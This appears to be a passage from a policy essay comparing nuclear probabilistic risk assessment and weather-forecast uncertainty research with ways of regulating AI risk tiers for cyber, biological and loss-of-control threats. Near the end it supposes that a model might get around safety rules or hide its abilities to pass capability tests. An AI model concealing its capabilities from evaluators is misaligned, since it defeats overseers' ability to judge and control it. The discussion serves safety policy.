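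Until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulator used probabilities only for special questions, such as whether aircraft or tornadoes threatened a site. Two major inquiries into the accident recommended wider use. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), a formal policy statement, committed the agency to using risk assessment more in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed, and in a way that "complements" the fixed rules. According to Coyne (2024), of the NRC, the agency is still developing data, tools and methods in line with the statement.

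Under the policy, the NRC uses estimates to help decide which rules matter most, justify new ones and relax those stricter than safety requires. Operators must obey an existing rule until the agency formally changes it, however small the estimated risk. The agency declined to use risk estimates to define how serious a violation is, though it may take them into account.

The NRC received 17 letters about its draft policy. One commenter worried that it favoured deregulation, and another that it would add a new layer of rules. Either was possible, because the agency had deliberately allowed risk estimates to tighten or loosen its requirements. It wanted the estimates to be as realistic as practicable and the supporting data to be public. It judged that the industry's own plant studies did not yet provide a complete basis for decisions, and urged companies to standardise their methods and assumptions.

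One letter urged the NRC not to let uncertainty delay the use of estimates. The agency replied that any regulatory approach involves uncertainty, and that risk assessment often exposes gaps in knowledge but does not create them. The agency had left rupture of the reactor vessel off the list of accidents in its fixed rules because it considered one too improbable, which was a judgement about probability even though no number appeared in the rule. An AI developer makes the same kind of judgement when it sets no threshold for a danger because the danger seems remote.

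Capability tiers with published estimates are the closest match to the nuclear system, but the fixed rules are weaker for AI. Nuclear engineers can calculate whether a cooling system will cope with a broken pipe, while AI developers have no equivalent calculation for a general-purpose model. Touzet and colleagues also point out that a model may find ways around a safety rule. These weaknesses are a reason not to let estimates relax the fixed rules yet. However, an AI developer whose estimate could only add safeguards would have little reason to pay for a good one, whereas nuclear operators could hope that a good risk study would free them from unnecessary rules.

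### Probabilities and warnings

Publishing an estimate is useful only if readers make better decisions with it than with a label. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a similar test with weather forecasts, in which 304 psychology students managed a road maintenance company for 120 imaginary winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17 per cent. Some students saw forecasts with probabilities, while others saw forecasts with advice on whether to salt, much like an official warning.

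In the more accurate of the two sets of forecasts, the average forecast was 34°F and the average chance of freezing was about 25 per cent. A student who saw only "34°F" would probably have thought the roads safe. But the expected penalty for doing nothing that night was about $1,500, so salting was the better choice. The label on a model just under a capability threshold can mislead people in the same way, because it doesn't show the substantial chance that the model is dangerous.

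LeClerc found across several experiments that people consistently made better decisions when forecasts included uncertainty estimates, though the best way to express them varied with the situation. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) also found that these estimates reduced the effect of inaccurate forecasts. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that numbers such as "30% chance" helped people tell when they needed to act and increased their trust in the forecast, and that people did not need higher education to benefit.

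The evidence is less encouraging for unlikely events. LeClerc cites an earlier experiment in which probabilities did not help people when the chance of freezing was low but salting was still worthwhile. People may also come to underestimate the probability of an unlikely event after repeatedly seeing it not happen. AI catastrophes would be far rarer than freezing nights, and officials would not get 120 rounds of practice.

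Warnings without probabilities often fail too. When Hurricane Ike approached the American Gulf coast in 2008, 40 per cent of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders, although officials had warned of "certain death". When Hurricane Sandy approached New York in 2012, only 33 per cent of people interviewed from the city's most exposed zone left. These figures do not show that a probability would have persuaded more people, since many things affect such decisions, including the cost of leaving, but they do undermine the assumption that a clear category is enough to make people act.

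For AI, these results favour publishing estimates for fairly common harms, where readers can learn from experience. For rare disasters, they favour a rule that requires action even if the small probability alarms no one.

### Which arrangement suits which risk

The arrangements depend on different kinds of evidence, so a regulator could use different ones for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The table contains a rough judgement of what is feasible now.

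| Arrangement | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier cut from expected harm | As a trial, with wide margins | Scenario tiers instead | Scenario or capability tiers instead |
| Capability threshold set with a risk model | Yes | Yes, but only roughly | Hardly |
| Capability tier with a published estimate | Yes | Yes, with the details kept for trusted reviewers | Only as a wide range with reasons |
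| Estimate alone | Not yet | No | No |

Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the best place to start with tiers of expected harm, because records of attacks go back to before advanced AI and organisations already report many incidents. They also expect AI to break into weak systems before well-defended ones, so smaller losses should give some warning of larger ones.

Touzet and colleagues are more cautious because data on rare, costly attacks are scarce, attacks can spread from one system to another, and attackers adapt to new defences, so past losses are an unreliable guide. Businesses already use Factor Analysis of Information Risk to express cyber risk in dollars, but in practice they often treat the factors as independent and put a ceiling on losses, and either shortcut can understate the worst cases. A regulator could therefore try tiers of expected harm for ordinary cybercrime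 and keep capability thresholds for attacks on power grids and other critical systems.

Biological misuse has no comparable stream of small incidents. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic without AI between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and suppose a model would triple it. The model would add between 0.002 and 0.2 percentage points. If the limit were 0.01 points, the added risk could be well below the limit or 20 times as high. Developers can't base a release decision on an estimate this wide, but they can still use it to help place a capability threshold. Analysts can work out beforehand how large an increase in novices' success rate would be worrying across most of the range, and the developer can then test for that increase.

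Loss of control is the hardest case for every arrangement. It has no baseline, and Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate its severity, because the possible outcomes vary so much. Touzet and colleagues write that nobody can test for such a catastrophe directly, and that it is hard to know which observations would be signs of one. Capability thresholds have a similar problem, since a system that hid its abilities would pass the capability test as well as lower the risk estimate.

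Developers therefore need some safeguards that do not depend on how the model behaves in tests. The preliminary tier in Caputo and colleagues' scheme comes close, because it is based on the model's computing power, data and design, which the model cannot disguise. It may not match the model's eventual capabilities, but it would at least put protections in place before training starts.

Estimates can still help developers choose those protections. American submarine inspectors refuse to certify a boat on the basis of probabilities. But Touzet and colleagues describe engineers who estimated the likelihood of fires from new lithium-ion batteries, which had no verified record, and used the results to improve the design. An AI developer could similarly ask specialists which safeguard is most likely to fail, or which two might fail together, and strengthen them without using the overall risk estimate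 to argue that the model is safe to release.
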